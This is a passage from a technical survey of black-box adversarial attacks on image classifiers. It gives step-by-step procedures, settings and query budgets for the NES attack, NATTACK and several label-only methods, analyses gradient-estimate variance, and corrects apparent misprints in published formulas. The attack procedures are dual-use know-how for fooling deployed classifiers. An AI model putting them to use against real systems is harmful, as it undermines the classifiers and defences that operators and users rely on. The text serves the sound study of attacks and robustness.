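The researchers say the logarithm helps because it amplifies small changes in the model's output, which fits the table above. But RIBA is unusually sensitive to the size of the reward. It trains a small network to predict the reward of a perturbation and balances that prediction against a bonus for randomness, so rewards that hardly vary give the network little to learn from, and the bonus can outweigh them. The researchers also kept all other settings at the values they had tuned with the logarithm, so retuning without it might have closed part of the gap. The result is good evidence for using log-probabilities, but the factor of five probably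 doesn't apply to an attack that keeps only signs.

### Only the top class and its score

Some models return scores for only a few top classes. Ilyas and colleagues call this the partial-information setting and test its hardest case, in which the model returns only the top label and its probability. An untargeted attacker can still use p_y as the loss until the label changes. A targeted attacker starting from the original image can't compute a loss, because the target class doesn't appear in the answer.

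Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from a photograph that the model already assigns to the target class. They clip it so that no coordinate differs from the original image by more than 0.5, and then shrink this box towards the allowed radius of 0.05. Each round works as follows:

1. The attack estimates the gradient of p_t with an NES batch and takes a step that should raise p_t.
2. It checks that the target is still the top class. If not, it tries shorter steps.
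3. If a step works, it shrinks the box by 0.001. If even the shortest step fails, it goes back to the previous image and box and shrinks more slowly.

The target class stays on top throughout, so its probability is always visible. The attack needs many queries because of the shrinking. Shrinking from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes at least 450 rounds, or 22,500 queries at 50 per gradient estimate, which is already about twice the median for the attack with full scores.

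### Only a label

For models that return a ranked list of k labels without scores, Ilyas and colleagues define R(x) = k − rank(t), which is higher when the target label t ranks higher in the list. With k = 1, the attacker can only see whether the target is on top, so R is a step function, flat everywhere except at the decision boundary.

To obtain a graded quantity, they average R over random noise:

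S(x) = E[R(x + δ)], with each coordinate of δ uniform between −μ and μ.

Just inside the target's region, most noisy copies of the image still get the target label. On the boundary about half do, and just outside it fewer than half do. This share changes gradually as the image moves, so S has a slope where R is flat. The same kind of smoothing turned the step-shaped loss into a curve earlier, but here the noise is uniform instead of Gaussian. The attack uses S in place of p_t and otherwise runs as in the partial-information setting, again starting from an image of the target class.

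That starting point is essential because the graded zone is very thin. In the experiments μ was 0.001. If the boundary is flat, the noise moves an image perpendicular to it by a distance with standard deviation μ/√3, or about 0.0006. An image 0.003 from the boundary would be about five standard deviations away, and practically all its noisy copies would get the same label. The attack works because shrinking the box repeatedly pushes the image up against the boundary.

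The attacker can't observe S and has to estimate it from noisy copies, of which the experiments use 50. With k = 1, the estimated share is a multiple of 0.02 and has a standard error of up to 0.07. Each loss value therefore takes 50 queries, and a gradient estimate from 50 loss values takes 2,500.

Dividing the 2018 medians for targeted attacks on Inception-v3 by the cost of one gradient estimate, and ignoring the queries spent on checks, shows where the queries went:

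| Feedback | Median queries | Approximate gradient estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All class scores | 11,550 | 230 |
| Top label and its score | 49,624 | 990 |
| Top label only | 2.7 million | 1,080 |

Without the last score, the attack used 54 times as many queries. Nearly all of that increase comes from using 50 queries for each loss value, because the two restricted attacks need almost the same number of gradient estimates.

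Many of these queries look avoidable. The score-function estimator works directly on a step-shaped loss, so the attacker could use each label as a loss value and draw a new search direction for every query. The expected gradient would be the same, since the noise still averages out. With the same 2,500 queries, the variance would be no higher and usually lower, because averaging over copies around one sample reduces only the noise in its label, while drawing new directions also reduces the noise from the choice of directions.

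In outline, HopSkipJumpAttack, a label-only method from 2020, finds the decision boundary by bisection, then uses the labels of random samples nearby to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*).

### Distance as the loss

Several recent label-only attacks use a distance in place of the model's confidence. For a direction d, let g(d) be the smallest r at which the image x + r·d gets a label that the attacker wants. If a ray crosses the boundary only once, ten bisection queries locate the crossing to within 0.001 on an interval of length 1, with no sampling noise. A single query at the best radius so far shows whether a new direction does better, so the attacker can reject a bad direction without bisection.

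For untargeted attacks, this has reduced the number of queries needed to that of attacks with full scores, or below. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches over directions whose coordinates are each +1 or −1. On 200 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-50 as the target and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, the method succeeded on 97.5% within 1,000 queries, with a median of 36 queries. RayS, an earlier method of the same kind, reached 89.5% with a median of 226. Against an ImageNet network trained on adversarial examples, the two versions of the newer method succeeded on only about half the images within the same query limit.

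Distance can fail as a loss in the same way as a flat probability. Duwe and colleagues search with a Gaussian distribution and give each sample a loss equal to its distance from the original image, plus a large penalty if it doesn't fool the model. If every sample in a batch gets the correct label, all receive the same penalty, so the loss only favours samples closer to the original. They therefore keep the distribution centred on the original image and widen it until it reaches the boundary. They gave each untargeted attack 30,000 queries because they wanted the smallest possible ℓ2 perturbation rather than any success within a fixed radius. Such goals may explain why *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), a paper on a defence, still gives a figure of up to tens of thousands of queries for label-only attacks.

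Targeted attacks remain much harder. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) starts from an image of the target class and changes mainly its smooth areas, leaving the edges of objects in place. This attack needed 251 queries on average to cut the ℓ2 distance to the original image by 60%, against 845 for the next best method. But the result is still far from the original. On a ResNet-50, the median ℓ2 distance after 400 queries was 48.8, while an image within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 can be at most 19.4 away at that resolution. The 251 queries therefore aren't comparable to the 2.7 million reported in 2018.

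*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it counts targeted successes within an ℓ∞ radius. On ImageNet, its attack succeeded on 40.2% of 1,000 images within 5,000 queries when it had one example image of the target class, and on 77.4% when it had 30. The radius was 0.2, four times the 0.05 that Ilyas and colleagues used, and the attack was on a different network (DenseNet-121). The number of queries needed has therefore clearly fallen for an easier version of the task, but these results don't show how much it has fallen at a radius of 0.05.

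Most of the failures on ImageNet seem to occur before there is any distance to reduce. The attack by Yuan and colleagues also restricts itself to directions whose components are all +1 or −1, and many rays in these directions never enter the target class's region, which leaves g(d) infinite. About 10% of rays reached the target class when their directions were derived from the difference between the original and an image of that class, compared with 0.5% when the second image came from another class. Even with a budget of 10,000 queries just for finding a usable direction, the attack found one for only 42% of the images when it had one example of the target class, and for 75% when it had ten.

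## Two complete attacks, step by step

Besides a loss and a gradient estimate, an attack needs a starting point, a rule for the size of each step, and a way to keep the altered image inside the allowed set S. The NES attack by Ilyas and colleagues and NATTACK by Li and colleagues use the same estimator but differ in these other parts. Against some defended models, NATTACK succeeds about twice as often as the NES attack.

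### The NES attack

When the model returns all class scores, the NES attack keeps a single altered image x′, which starts out equal to the original x. One round of a targeted attack, with the settings that Ilyas and colleagues used on Inception-v3, goes like this:

1. Draw 25 vectors u of standard normal noise, with one number for each coordinate of the image.
2. For each u, query the model at x′ + σu and at x′ − σu, with σ = 0.001, and record the probability p_t of the target class. This takes 50 queries.
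3. Combine the answers into the estimate ĝ = [1/(50σ)] Σ [p_t(x′ + σu) − p_t(x′ − σu)] u, where the sum runs over the 25 pairs.
4. Move every coordinate of x′ by 0.01, up where ĝ is positive and down where it is negative.
5. Clip every coordinate that has ended up more than 0.05 from its original value back to that limit.

The attack repeats this until the model gives x′ the target label or the budget runs out. A coordinate that moved the same way every time would reach its limit after five rounds, but the median attack took about 230. Most of the remaining rounds probably corrected coordinates that a noisy estimate had moved the wrong way, or whose best direction shifted as the rest of the image changed.

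The published description is ambiguous in two places. In the text, n = 50 is the total number of queries per estimate, but the pseudocode draws n pairs, which would require 100 queries. The median of 11,550 queries is a multiple of 50 but not of 100, which is weak evidence for 50. The printed update subtracts the step, which is correct for lowering a loss. If ĝ is the gradient of the target probability, however, the step has to be added, as it is in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, where the NES attack is one of six interchangeable components.

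Ilyas and colleagues also mention momentum, which carries part of the earlier estimates into the current one, and they leave adjusting the step size to their code. A library version, MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.natural_evolutionary_strategy*, by default sets momentum to 0.9 and keeps the step size between 0.00005 and 0.01.

### NATTACK

NATTACK moves the mean μ of a Gaussian instead of an image. The Gaussian lives in a latent space, where a coordinate can take any value, and a fixed map turns each sample into an image. The search starts near μ = artanh(2x − 1), the point that the map sends to the original image, unless a trained network supplies a better start. One round has six steps:

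1. Draw b = 300 vectors u_i of standard normal noise and set z_i = μ + σu_i, with σ² = 0.01, so σ = 0.1.
2. Map each sample to the pixel range with g(z) = ½(tanh z + 1), coordinate by coordinate.
3. Compute the offset g(z_i) − x, clip each of its coordinates to between −ε and ε, and add the result to x. For an ℓ2 limit, shrink the whole offset until its length is at most the radius.
4. Query the model with each of the 300 images and compute the margin loss f_i = max(0, log p_y − max_{k≠y} log p_k).
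5. Standardise the losses by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which keeps the step length stable. Call the results f̂_i.
6. Update the mean: μ ← μ − [η/(bσ)] Σ f̂_i u_i, with step size η = 0.008.

With a limit of 600 rounds, this can take up to 180,000 queries per image. Li and colleagues first used these settings for all their experiments, then tuned the step size and batch size for the remaining images.

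The effect of steps 2 and 3 on a pixel depends on its brightness. The table shows how the map acts on two pixels of different brightness, both with latent noise of +0.15 and a radius ε of 0.031.

| | Mid-grey pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Original value x | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Latent mean | 0 | 1.10 |
| Latent sample | 0.15 | 1.25 |
| Value after the tanh map | 0.574 | 0.924 |
| Offset from x | 0.074 | 0.024 |
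| Value after clipping | 0.531 | 0.924 |

The map has slope 2x(1 − x), which is 0.5 for the mid-grey pixel and 0.18 for the bright one. Latent noise with σ = 0.1 becomes pixel noise of about 0.05 for the mid-grey pixel and 0.018 for the bright one. In the first round, about 54% of the samples push the mid-grey pixel to one of its limits, compared with about 9% for the bright one. The NES attack's noise of 0.001 is up to 50 times narrower.

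NATTACK clips after it adds the noise, so every image it queries lies inside the ball. Each is also a valid image, because x and g(z) both lie between 0 and 1 and the clipped value lies between them. The attacker can therefore stop at the first image that the model mislabels. The NES attack adds the noise after the projection, so a queried image may lie a few thousandths outside the ball, and only x′ itself is sure to meet the limit.

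For ImageNet, Li and colleagues keep z at the size of a CIFAR-10 image, 32 × 32 × 3, and enlarge it by interpolation before applying the tanh. This leaves 3,072 coordinates to search, as in the first stage of ZOO on large images. Presumably the enlarged z is added to the latent version of the full photograph. The printed formula, taken literally, would replace the photograph with a blurred copy, because a grid that small can't hold its detail.

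### Two slips and some very different settings

Two formulas in the NATTACK paper look like misprints. The starting point is given as arctan(2x − 1), but the inverse of tanh is artanh. For a pixel at 0.9, the arctangent gives 0.67, which the map turns into 0.79, well outside a ball of radius 0.031 around 0.9. The clip for the ℓ∞ ball is given as min(δ, τ), where δ is the offset and τ the radius. This limits how much a pixel can brighten but not how much it can darken, which contradicts the paper's definition of the ball. DeepRobust, an open-source library of attacks and defences, uses artanh and a two-sided clip in its version of NATTACK, which supports reading both formulas as misprints.

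The same code includes two details that the pseudocode leaves out. It adds 10⁻⁷ to the standard deviation so that step 5 doesn't divide by zero when all the losses in a batch are equal, for instance when every sample fools the model and every loss is 0. It also checks for success only every tenth round. At 300 queries a round, this can add 2,700 queries to an attack that has already succeeded, so NATTACK's query count depends partly on how often the code checks for success.

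Published settings for NATTACK vary widely. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) used 100 samples per round and a larger step. The last column of the table below is a rough guide to the combined effect of the settings. Noise alone moves each coordinate of μ by about η/(σ√b) per round, because the standardised losses have a mean square of 1 and a single coordinate usually has little effect on the loss.

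| Version | Samples per round | σ | Step size η | Typical move of a latent coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 300 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Dong and colleagues | 100 | 0.32 (variance 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| DeepRobust, default | 300 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.2 |

A move of 1.2 takes a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to about 0.9 in one round, which is more than any usual limit allows. The default may be this large because the DeepRobust code takes images in the 28 × 28 format of MNIST digits, which have black backgrounds. A nearly black pixel with value 0.001 sits at −3.45 in latent space and has to move to −0.69 to reach a brightness of 0.2, the library's default radius. At 0.005 per round, that would take over 500 rounds in the same direction. A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would start at infinity, so a program has to move it slightly inwards first. The same default would make the attack very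 different from the published one on colour photographs.

### One update by hand

This example illustrates the update with two coordinates and four samples. Let μ = (0, 0) and σ = 0.1, and let the loss be 2 − 3z₁ − z₂. This formula replaces the map, clip, model and margin that normally turn a latent sample into a loss. Its gradient is (−3, −1) everywhere, so the mean should increase in both coordinates, three times as fast in the first. NATTACK draws its noise vectors independently, but this example uses two vectors and their negatives to keep the arithmetic short.

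| Noise u | Sample z = μ + σu | Loss | Standardised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.05) | 1.65 | −1.4 |
| (0.5, −1) | (0.05, −0.1) | 1.95 | −0.2 |
| (−1, −0.5) | (−0.1, −0.05) | 2.35 | 1.4 |
| (−0.5, 1) | (−0.05, 0.1) | 2.05 | 0.2 |

The raw estimate is the sum of each loss times its noise vector, divided by bσ = 0.4. The sum's first coordinate is 1.65 × 1 + 1.95 × 0.5 − 2.35 × 1 − 2.05 × 0.5 = −0.75, and its second is −0.25. The estimate is therefore (−1.875, −0.625).

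The estimate points in exactly the right direction because the two noise vectors happen to be perpendicular and equally long. It is 0.625 times as long as the true gradient because the squared noise values average 0.625 here, rather than the 1 expected for standard normal noise.

The four losses have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. Subtracting the mean has no effect on the estimate in this batch, since the noise vectors cancel in pairs. Dividing by 0.25 makes the estimate four times longer, (−7.5, −2.5). With η = 0.008 the mean moves to

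μ = (0, 0) − 0.008 × (−7.5, −2.5) = (0.06, 0.02),

and the loss there is 2 − 0.18 − 0.02 = 1.80, down from 2.00. With the raw estimate, the same η would have moved the mean only to (0.015, 0.005), where the loss is 1.95. If every loss in the batch were ten times larger, the standard deviation would be too, and the standardised step would stay the same.

The NES attack would keep only the signs of the raw estimate. If z is treated as the image itself, a step of 0.01 gives (0.01, 0.01) and a loss of 1.96. This doesn't mean that NES is slower than NATTACK, because its step is measured in brightness and NATTACK's in latent units. Keeping only the signs discards the fact that the first coordinate affects the loss three times as much as the second, but this matters little under an ℓ∞ limit. In a box of radius 0.05 around the origin, the loss is lowest at the corner (0.05, 0.05), which equal steps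 reach in five rounds. If the steps were proportional to the gradient, the first coordinate would reach its limit when the second had covered only a third of the distance.

### Where the projection goes

Both attacks end up with an image inside the ball, but they estimate the gradients of different functions. In the NES attack the smoothed loss is the average of f(x′ + σu), taken over noisy images that may lie outside S, and the projection comes after the step. In NATTACK the smoothed objective is

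J(μ) = E[f(proj(g(μ + σu)))],

where proj stands for the clipping in step 3, so J averages only over images that the attacker may submit.

To see the effect in one pixel, suppose its limits are 0.469 and 0.531, the tanh map is left out, and the loss falls by 1 for each unit of brightness. If the projection comes after the step, the expected gradient estimate is −1 at every pixel value, including the upper limit. Once the pixel reaches that limit, the attack keeps pushing it past the limit and the projection moves it back each round.

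If the projection is inside J, samples beyond a limit count as samples at that limit. The slope of J is −1 times the share of samples that fall between the limits. With noise of width 0.05, that share is 46% when the mean is in the middle of the interval, 39% when it is at the upper limit, and 2% when it is 0.1 beyond that limit. The slope shrinks as the mean moves past the limit because moving it further hardly changes the images the model receives.

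An attack that projects afterwards can also follow gradient estimates toward improvements that lie beyond a pixel's limit. Suppose the loss were flat up to 0.54 and then dropped. With wide noise around a pixel at its limit of 0.531, some samples would land past 0.54, and the updates would keep pushing the pixel against its limit without lowering the loss. At the published width of 0.001 the noise rarely reaches that far, so this is mostly a problem for wider search distributions.

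The difference in noise may matter more. In NATTACK, a coordinate whose mean lies far beyond a limit has the same value in practically every sample, so it no longer adds noise to the loss comparisons used to update the other coordinates. The NES attack varies every coordinate in every query until the end. Li and colleagues say only that treating the projection as part of the function evaluation is "more stable", and the reduced noise could be one reason.

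The drawback is that a coordinate far past the wrong limit may take many rounds to drift back, because the batch contains almost no information about it. In the NES attack, the same coordinate would sit exactly at the limit, and a single step of the opposite sign would bring it 0.01 inside.

RIBA, the attack modelled on reinforcement learning, also puts the constraint inside the objective, but it swaps the roles that tanh and clip have in NATTACK. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* defines the altered image as clip(x + ε·tanh δ, 0, 1). The tanh keeps the perturbation within the radius and the clip keeps each pixel between 0 and 1, so clipping affects only pixels that are nearly black or nearly white. NATTACK uses tanh for the pixel range and clip for the radius, so with a radius as small as 0.031, clipping affects a large share of the coordinates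 from the start.

### From the NES attack to NATTACK

Li and colleagues tested the differences by adding them one at a time to the NES attack. They attacked two defended CIFAR-10 models, Therm-Adv and SAP, with a radius of 0.031. Therm-Adv encodes each pixel's brightness in discrete levels and is trained on adversarial examples. SAP drops neurons at random during each evaluation. The table gives attack success rates, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

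| Version | Therm-Adv | SAP |
|---|---|---|
| NES attack | 42.3% | 96.2% |
| Projection moved inside the objective | 54.7% | 97.7% |
| Tanh change of variables added | 83.3% | 98.9% |
| Standardised losses added | 90.9% | 100% |
| NATTACK | 91.2% | 100% |

On Therm-Adv, moving the projection accounts for 12.4 points, the change of variables for 28.6 and the standardised losses for 7.6. The remaining 0.3-point difference could easily be chance, but the others are far too large to be. If the ablation used all of the 88.5% of the 10,000 test images that the model classifies correctly, the standard error of a difference between two rates near 91% is about 0.4 points.

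On SAP, query counts distinguish the two attacks better than success rates do, because the NES attack already succeeded on nearly every image. In a separate comparison on six defended models, Li and colleagues found that NATTACK needed fewer queries than the NES attack at most success rates. On SAP, it needed fewer only for success rates above 80%.

The table is good evidence that the combined changes help a lot on Therm-Adv, but how much each one contributes is less certain. The gain from a change can depend on which others are already in place, and the experiment tested them in only one order. Some changes also seem to be missing from the list. With mirrored pairs and a sign step, standardising the losses would do almost nothing, because the mean cancels within each pair and the sign step ignores the scale. (Momentum could still give standardising some effect, since it adds up estimates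 from different rounds.) The 7.6-point gain from standardising therefore suggests that the mirrored pairs, the sign step or both were no longer in use by that stage.

The effect of the change of variables is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It makes mid-grey pixels move most, but it also changes the meaning of σ, since a latent width of 0.1 corresponds to a width of at most 0.05 in brightness. Li and colleagues tuned the width and batch size of the NES attack for their main comparison, so its 42.3% is not simply due to a poor default. The paper gives no widths for the intermediate versions, however, and part of the 28.6 points may come from a better width, especially on a model whose discrete brightness levels make the loss jump.

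### Does NATTACK avoid estimating a gradient?

Li and colleagues explain their results by saying that some networks are not smooth, which makes the NES attack's gradient estimates unreliable. They say NATTACK does not depend on the network's gradient at all. Dong and colleagues repeat this claim, describing NATTACK as an attack that "does not estimate the gradient" and learns a Gaussian instead.

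That is true of the gradient of f with respect to the image, but step 6 of NATTACK estimates a different gradient, ∇μ J. It uses the score-function estimator, with standardised losses in place of raw ones. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) make this explicit for *AdvFlow*, a closely related attack that replaces the tanh map with a generative model. They write the objective with the projection inside, derive its gradient with the log-likelihood trick, and estimate that gradient from samples.

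The NES attack also estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, so the two attacks differ less than claimed. Li and colleagues introduce the NES estimate as an approximation, ∇f(x′) ≈ ∇E[f(z)], and the attack estimates only the right-hand side. The attacks differ in how much they smooth f. Noise of up to 0.05 removes much more of the roughness of f than noise of 0.001, which leaves most of it in place.

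NATTACK would lose this advantage if its width were small. As σ shrinks, and as long as no clipping occurs, the chain rule gives

∂J/∂μ_i ≈ 2x′_i(1 − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x′_i,

where x′ = g(μ). Apart from a factor that depends on brightness, this is the gradient of f, and a narrow version of NATTACK would be estimating it just as the NES attack does. The map brings in the same factor again when a change in μ becomes a change in the image. For equal gradients, the expected move of a pixel at 0.95 is then about 28 times smaller than that of a mid-grey one.

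Li and colleagues also state that the expected loss decreases at every iteration, with some oscillation in practice. This holds for an exact gradient if the step is small enough. With a gradient estimated from 300 samples, an iteration can increase the expected loss, and steps as large as the DeepRobust default can overshoot even when the direction is right. The experiments strongly support NATTACK's higher success rates, but the absence of gradient estimation can't explain them. A wider search distribution and a constraint inside the objective are more likely explanations, and the NES attack could adopt both.

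## Batch size, noise and the width of the distribution

The NES attack uses 50 queries per update and noise of width 0.001, while NATTACK uses 300 queries and a width of 0.1. Whether these settings make sense depends on how noisy the gradient estimate from one batch is. This noise has an exact formula if the loss is nearly linear over the region the batch covers.

### The variance of one batch

Suppose that near μ the loss is f(μ + σu) = f(μ) + σ g·u, where g is its gradient and u is standard normal noise in d dimensions. One term of the score-function estimate is then

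f(μ + σu) u/σ = f(μ) u/σ + (g·u) u.

The part with f(μ) averages zero and the other part averages g, so the estimate is correct on average. Its total variance is the expected squared distance from g, summed over all coordinates. Two facts about Gaussian noise are enough to compute it: E‖u‖² = d, and E[(g·u)²‖u‖²] = (d + 2)‖g‖². The cross term contains an odd number of noise factors and averages zero. Subtracting ‖g‖² for the mean, and dividing by b because the samples are independent, gives

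total variance = [f(μ)² d/σ² + (d + 1)‖g‖²] / b.

The term with f(μ) comes from the overall level of the loss, which contains no information about the gradient's direction. The term with ‖g‖² arises because the gradient has d coordinates, but each loss evaluation returns only one number.

With f(μ) = 2, ‖g‖² = 10, σ = 0.1 and the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, the level term contributes 4 × 3,072/0.01 = 1,228,800 to the variance of a one-sample estimate, and the slope term contributes 3,073 × 10 = 30,730. An attacker who knew f(μ) and subtracted it from every loss would remove the level term, which is about 98% of the variance. No other constant baseline does as well here, because a baseline c leaves a level term of (f(μ) − c)² d/σ².

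The level matters more as the distribution narrows. Its term is 40 times the slope term in this example, but would be 400,000 times the slope term at the NES width of 0.001, so a narrow search is practically hopeless without some kind of baseline.

### Baselines, ranks and mirrored pairs

The attacker can measure f(μ) with one query, which leaves b − 1 queries for the samples. Subtracting the batch's mean loss instead avoids the extra query, but that mean includes each sample's own loss with weight 1/b, so the subtraction also removes 1/b of the signal and shrinks the expected estimate to (1 − 1/b)g. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, derive the same factor for training language models by reinforcement learning. They point out that a squared-error measure counts this shrinkage as bias, even though the average estimate points exactly along the gradient.

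Comparing each loss with the mean of the other b − 1 losses removes the bias. But this leave-one-out difference is b/(b − 1) times the ordinary difference from the batch mean, so both versions give the same direction in every batch, and the choice doesn't matter to an attacker who tunes the step size. For a linear loss, both remove the level exactly. The variance relative to the squared length of the mean estimate is then (d + 1)/(b − 1), the same as if the attacker had used one of the b queries to measure f(μ).

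Standardisation, as in NATTACK, also keeps that direction, but makes the typical step length independent of how steep the loss is. Li and colleagues report that the attack then converges well with a constant learning rate, whereas it would otherwise need a schedule. But if the losses in a batch differ only by rounding errors, as they can on a plateau, standardisation turns those errors into a step of normal size.

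Wierstra et al. and Salimans et al. use rank-based weights, which replace each loss with a number that depends only on its position in the sorted batch. One extreme loss then can't dominate the update. Any increasing transformation of the loss also leaves the weights unchanged, so p_y and log p_y give the same update. With evenly spaced weights and a linear loss, ranking loses as much information as discarding about 4.5% of a large batch (an efficiency of 3/π). Recording only whether each loss is above or below the median still keeps 2/π of the information, or about 64%.

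Mirrored pairs remove the level in another way. For a linear loss,

[f(μ + σu) − f(μ − σu)] u/(2σ) = (g·u) u,

so f(μ) cancels exactly within each pair. But b queries now cover only b/2 directions, and the variance is 2(d + 1)‖g‖²/b, twice that of an ideal baseline. The table continues the example with b = 300. Its last column gives the typical cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, where 1 means a perfect direction and 0 a useless one.

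| Treatment of the losses | Expected estimate | Total variance | Typical cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | g | 4,198 | 0.05 |
| f(μ) known in advance | g | 102 | 0.30 |
| Batch mean subtracted | (1 − 1/300) g | 102 | 0.30 |
| Leave-one-out mean subtracted | g | 103 | 0.30 |
| Mirrored pairs | g | 205 | 0.22 |

The NES attack uses pairs even though they look like a poor choice here, and Ilyas and colleagues justify them by their record of improving NES. Pairs can improve NES and still be worse than subtracting a batch mean, because they are far better than no baseline at all. When the loss is curved, unlike in a linear example, pairs also cancel the effect of the curvature, which is the same at μ + σu and μ − σu. A baseline removes only the average effect of the curvature and leaves its variation from sample to sample as noise. By a rough calculation for large d, pairs become the better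 choice once curvature causes more of the variation in loss within a batch than the slope does. That is unlikely at a width of 0.001 on a smooth network, so the NES attack could probably have used its 50 queries better by subtracting a batch mean.

### How close the estimate comes to the gradient

Both attacks fix the length of their steps largely in advance, the NES attack by keeping only signs and NATTACK by standardising. The quality of an estimate then depends mainly on its direction. Suppose the attacker has removed the level and has m independent directions, which means m = b/2 for pairs and m = b − 1 for a batch mean. The estimate has an average component of ‖g‖ along the gradient, and its average squared length is ‖g‖²(1 + (d + 1)/m). Dividing the component by the root of the squared length gives the approximate cosine:

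cos ≈ √(m/(m + d + 1)).

With m = 300 and d = 3,072, roughly as in NATTACK, the cosine between the estimate and the gradient is about 0.30. With m = 25 and d = 268,203, as in the NES attack on Inception-v3, it is about 0.01, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the gradient, at 89.4 degrees.

The formula is a special case of one by Wei and colleagues, who also bound its error. Their bound is small only if the squared length of the estimate varies little between batches, and at m = 25 it is about 0.28, too large to be useful for a cosine of 0.01. A direct argument gives a much tighter estimate. In so many dimensions, 25 random directions are almost perpendicular to each other, so the cosine is very nearly the square root of (t₁² + … + t₂₅²)/d, where the t's are independent standard normal variables. The average of this square root is within about 1% of the formula. For a single direction,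 the formula is about 25% too high.

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) uses nearly the same expression, √(q/(D + q − 1)), for q directions of length 1 in D dimensions. The small difference comes from the lengths of the directions. Ma and Huang (2025) prove in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* that directions of fixed length reach the lowest possible variance for a given scale, while Gaussian directions do not because their lengths vary. The slope term has a factor of d − 1 for fixed-length directions and d + 1 for Gaussian ones. At d = 3,072 these factors differ by less than 0.1%, so Gaussian directions work almost as well for the attacker.

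Improving the gradient estimate with a larger batch takes many queries. Reaching a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the true gradient takes about d/3 random directions, where d is the dimension. With d random directions the cosine is still only 0.71, although changing one coordinate at a time would give the exact gradient of a linear loss in d + 1 queries. *Position* (2026), an essay on derivative-free optimisation in deep learning, describes the same trade-off and argues for estimators whose query count grows more slowly than the dimension.

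Part of the problem is that averaging counts the same information twice when two directions overlap. *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Lin, Song and Xu, 2025) corrects for this by projecting the gradient onto the space that the sampled directions span. If the loss is linear and nothing else is known about the gradient, no other estimate from the same query results gives a better direction on average. But at m = 300 and d = 3,072, projection raises the cosine only from 0.30 to 0.31, and at the NES attack's settings the gain disappears. Lin and colleagues also found almost no difference between averaging and projection when they fine-tuned a language model.

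### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss bound establishes

Ilyas and colleagues give a more encouraging theoretical bound, which doesn't include the dimension of the image. They cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss theorem, by which random projections roughly preserve lengths. They state that if the number of directions is of order −log(p)/δ², the squared length of the estimated gradient is within a factor of 1 ± δ of the true gradient's squared length, with probability at least 1 − 2p.

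The theorem can't be right about the estimate itself when batches are small. The average squared length worked out above is ‖g‖²(1 + (d + 1)/m), which for 25 directions on Inception-v3 is more than 10,000 times ‖g‖², so the estimate is about 104 times as long as the gradient. The theorem does cover the list of measured slopes, g·u₁ to g·u_m. The mean of their squares is close to ‖g‖² in any dimension, and with 25 directions it falls within 50% of ‖g‖² about 93% of the time. The extra length comes in when the attack multiplies each slope by its direction and adds up the results.

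The length of the list also doesn't show where the gradient points, because a gradient g and its opposite −g produce lists of the same length. Even a correct bound on the length of the estimate would be of little use to an attack that keeps only the signs of its components.

The mean of the squared slopes equals g·ĝ, the inner product of the gradient and the estimate, so the theorem does limit the estimate's component along the gradient. That component is within 50% of the correct size in about 93% of batches. With pairs and a linear loss, it can't be negative, because it is an average of squares. The bound doesn't cover the perpendicular noise, which makes up nearly the whole estimate.

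### Why a poor direction still lowers the loss

For a linear loss, movement perpendicular to the gradient g has no effect. A step of length s along an estimate whose cosine with the gradient is c lowers the loss by s·c·‖g‖, so a cosine of 0.01 gives 1% of the progress of an exact step of the same length. Over many rounds, the useful parts of the steps add up while the noise partly cancels. If the gradient hardly changes, 230 rounds of 25 directions estimate it about as well as a single batch of 5,750, and the cosine of the total movement is about 0.14, compared with 0.01 for one round.

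Each sign step in the NES attack can do only slightly better than chance. If the slope is equally steep in all 268,203 coordinates, the signal in each coordinate is about 0.01 times the standard deviation of the noise, so each coordinate moves the right way with probability 50.4%. About 2,070 more coordinates then move the right way than the wrong way, and the loss falls about 0.8% as much as it would if every coordinate moved the right way.

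Clipping limits what this can achieve. A coordinate that moves in steps of 0.01 between limits of ±0.05 can occupy 11 positions, and it moves among them almost at random, spending slightly more time on the right side. If the loss stayed linear and the attack used no momentum, the total reduction would level off after about a hundred rounds at 3% of the largest reduction possible in the box. Steps a tenth as long would raise this to about 25%, because more rounds contribute to each coordinate's position, but reaching it would take thousands of rounds. This is a reason to start with large steps and reduce them later. Real gradients are also uneven, which helps the attack because a coordinate ten times as steep as the average moves the right way about 54% of the time. Still, the calculation suggests that the NES attack succeeds on an undefended network because a small part of the available reduction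 is enough, and that a defence which removes the excess should make the attack much less effective.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares language models trained by evolution strategies with models trained by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses back-propagation. In models with three to four billion parameters, the two methods reached similar accuracy, yet the total changes they made to the parameters had a cosine of about 0.0001. This supports the general point that progress is possible in nearly perpendicular directions, but not the formula, because the paper compares two finished training runs rather than an estimate and a gradient.

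### Few accurate steps or many noisy ones

With a budget of L queries and b queries per update, the attack makes T = L/b updates. For a linear loss and steps of fixed length, small batches clearly win: halving b doubles the number of steps and reduces the cosine of each by a factor of only about 1.4. But the loss is not linear over long distances, and noise does harm once the loss curves. Suppose the slope changes by at most L_s per unit of distance. A step −ηĝ then lowers the expected loss by at least

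η‖g‖² − ½ L_s η² ‖g‖² (1 + (d + 1)/m).

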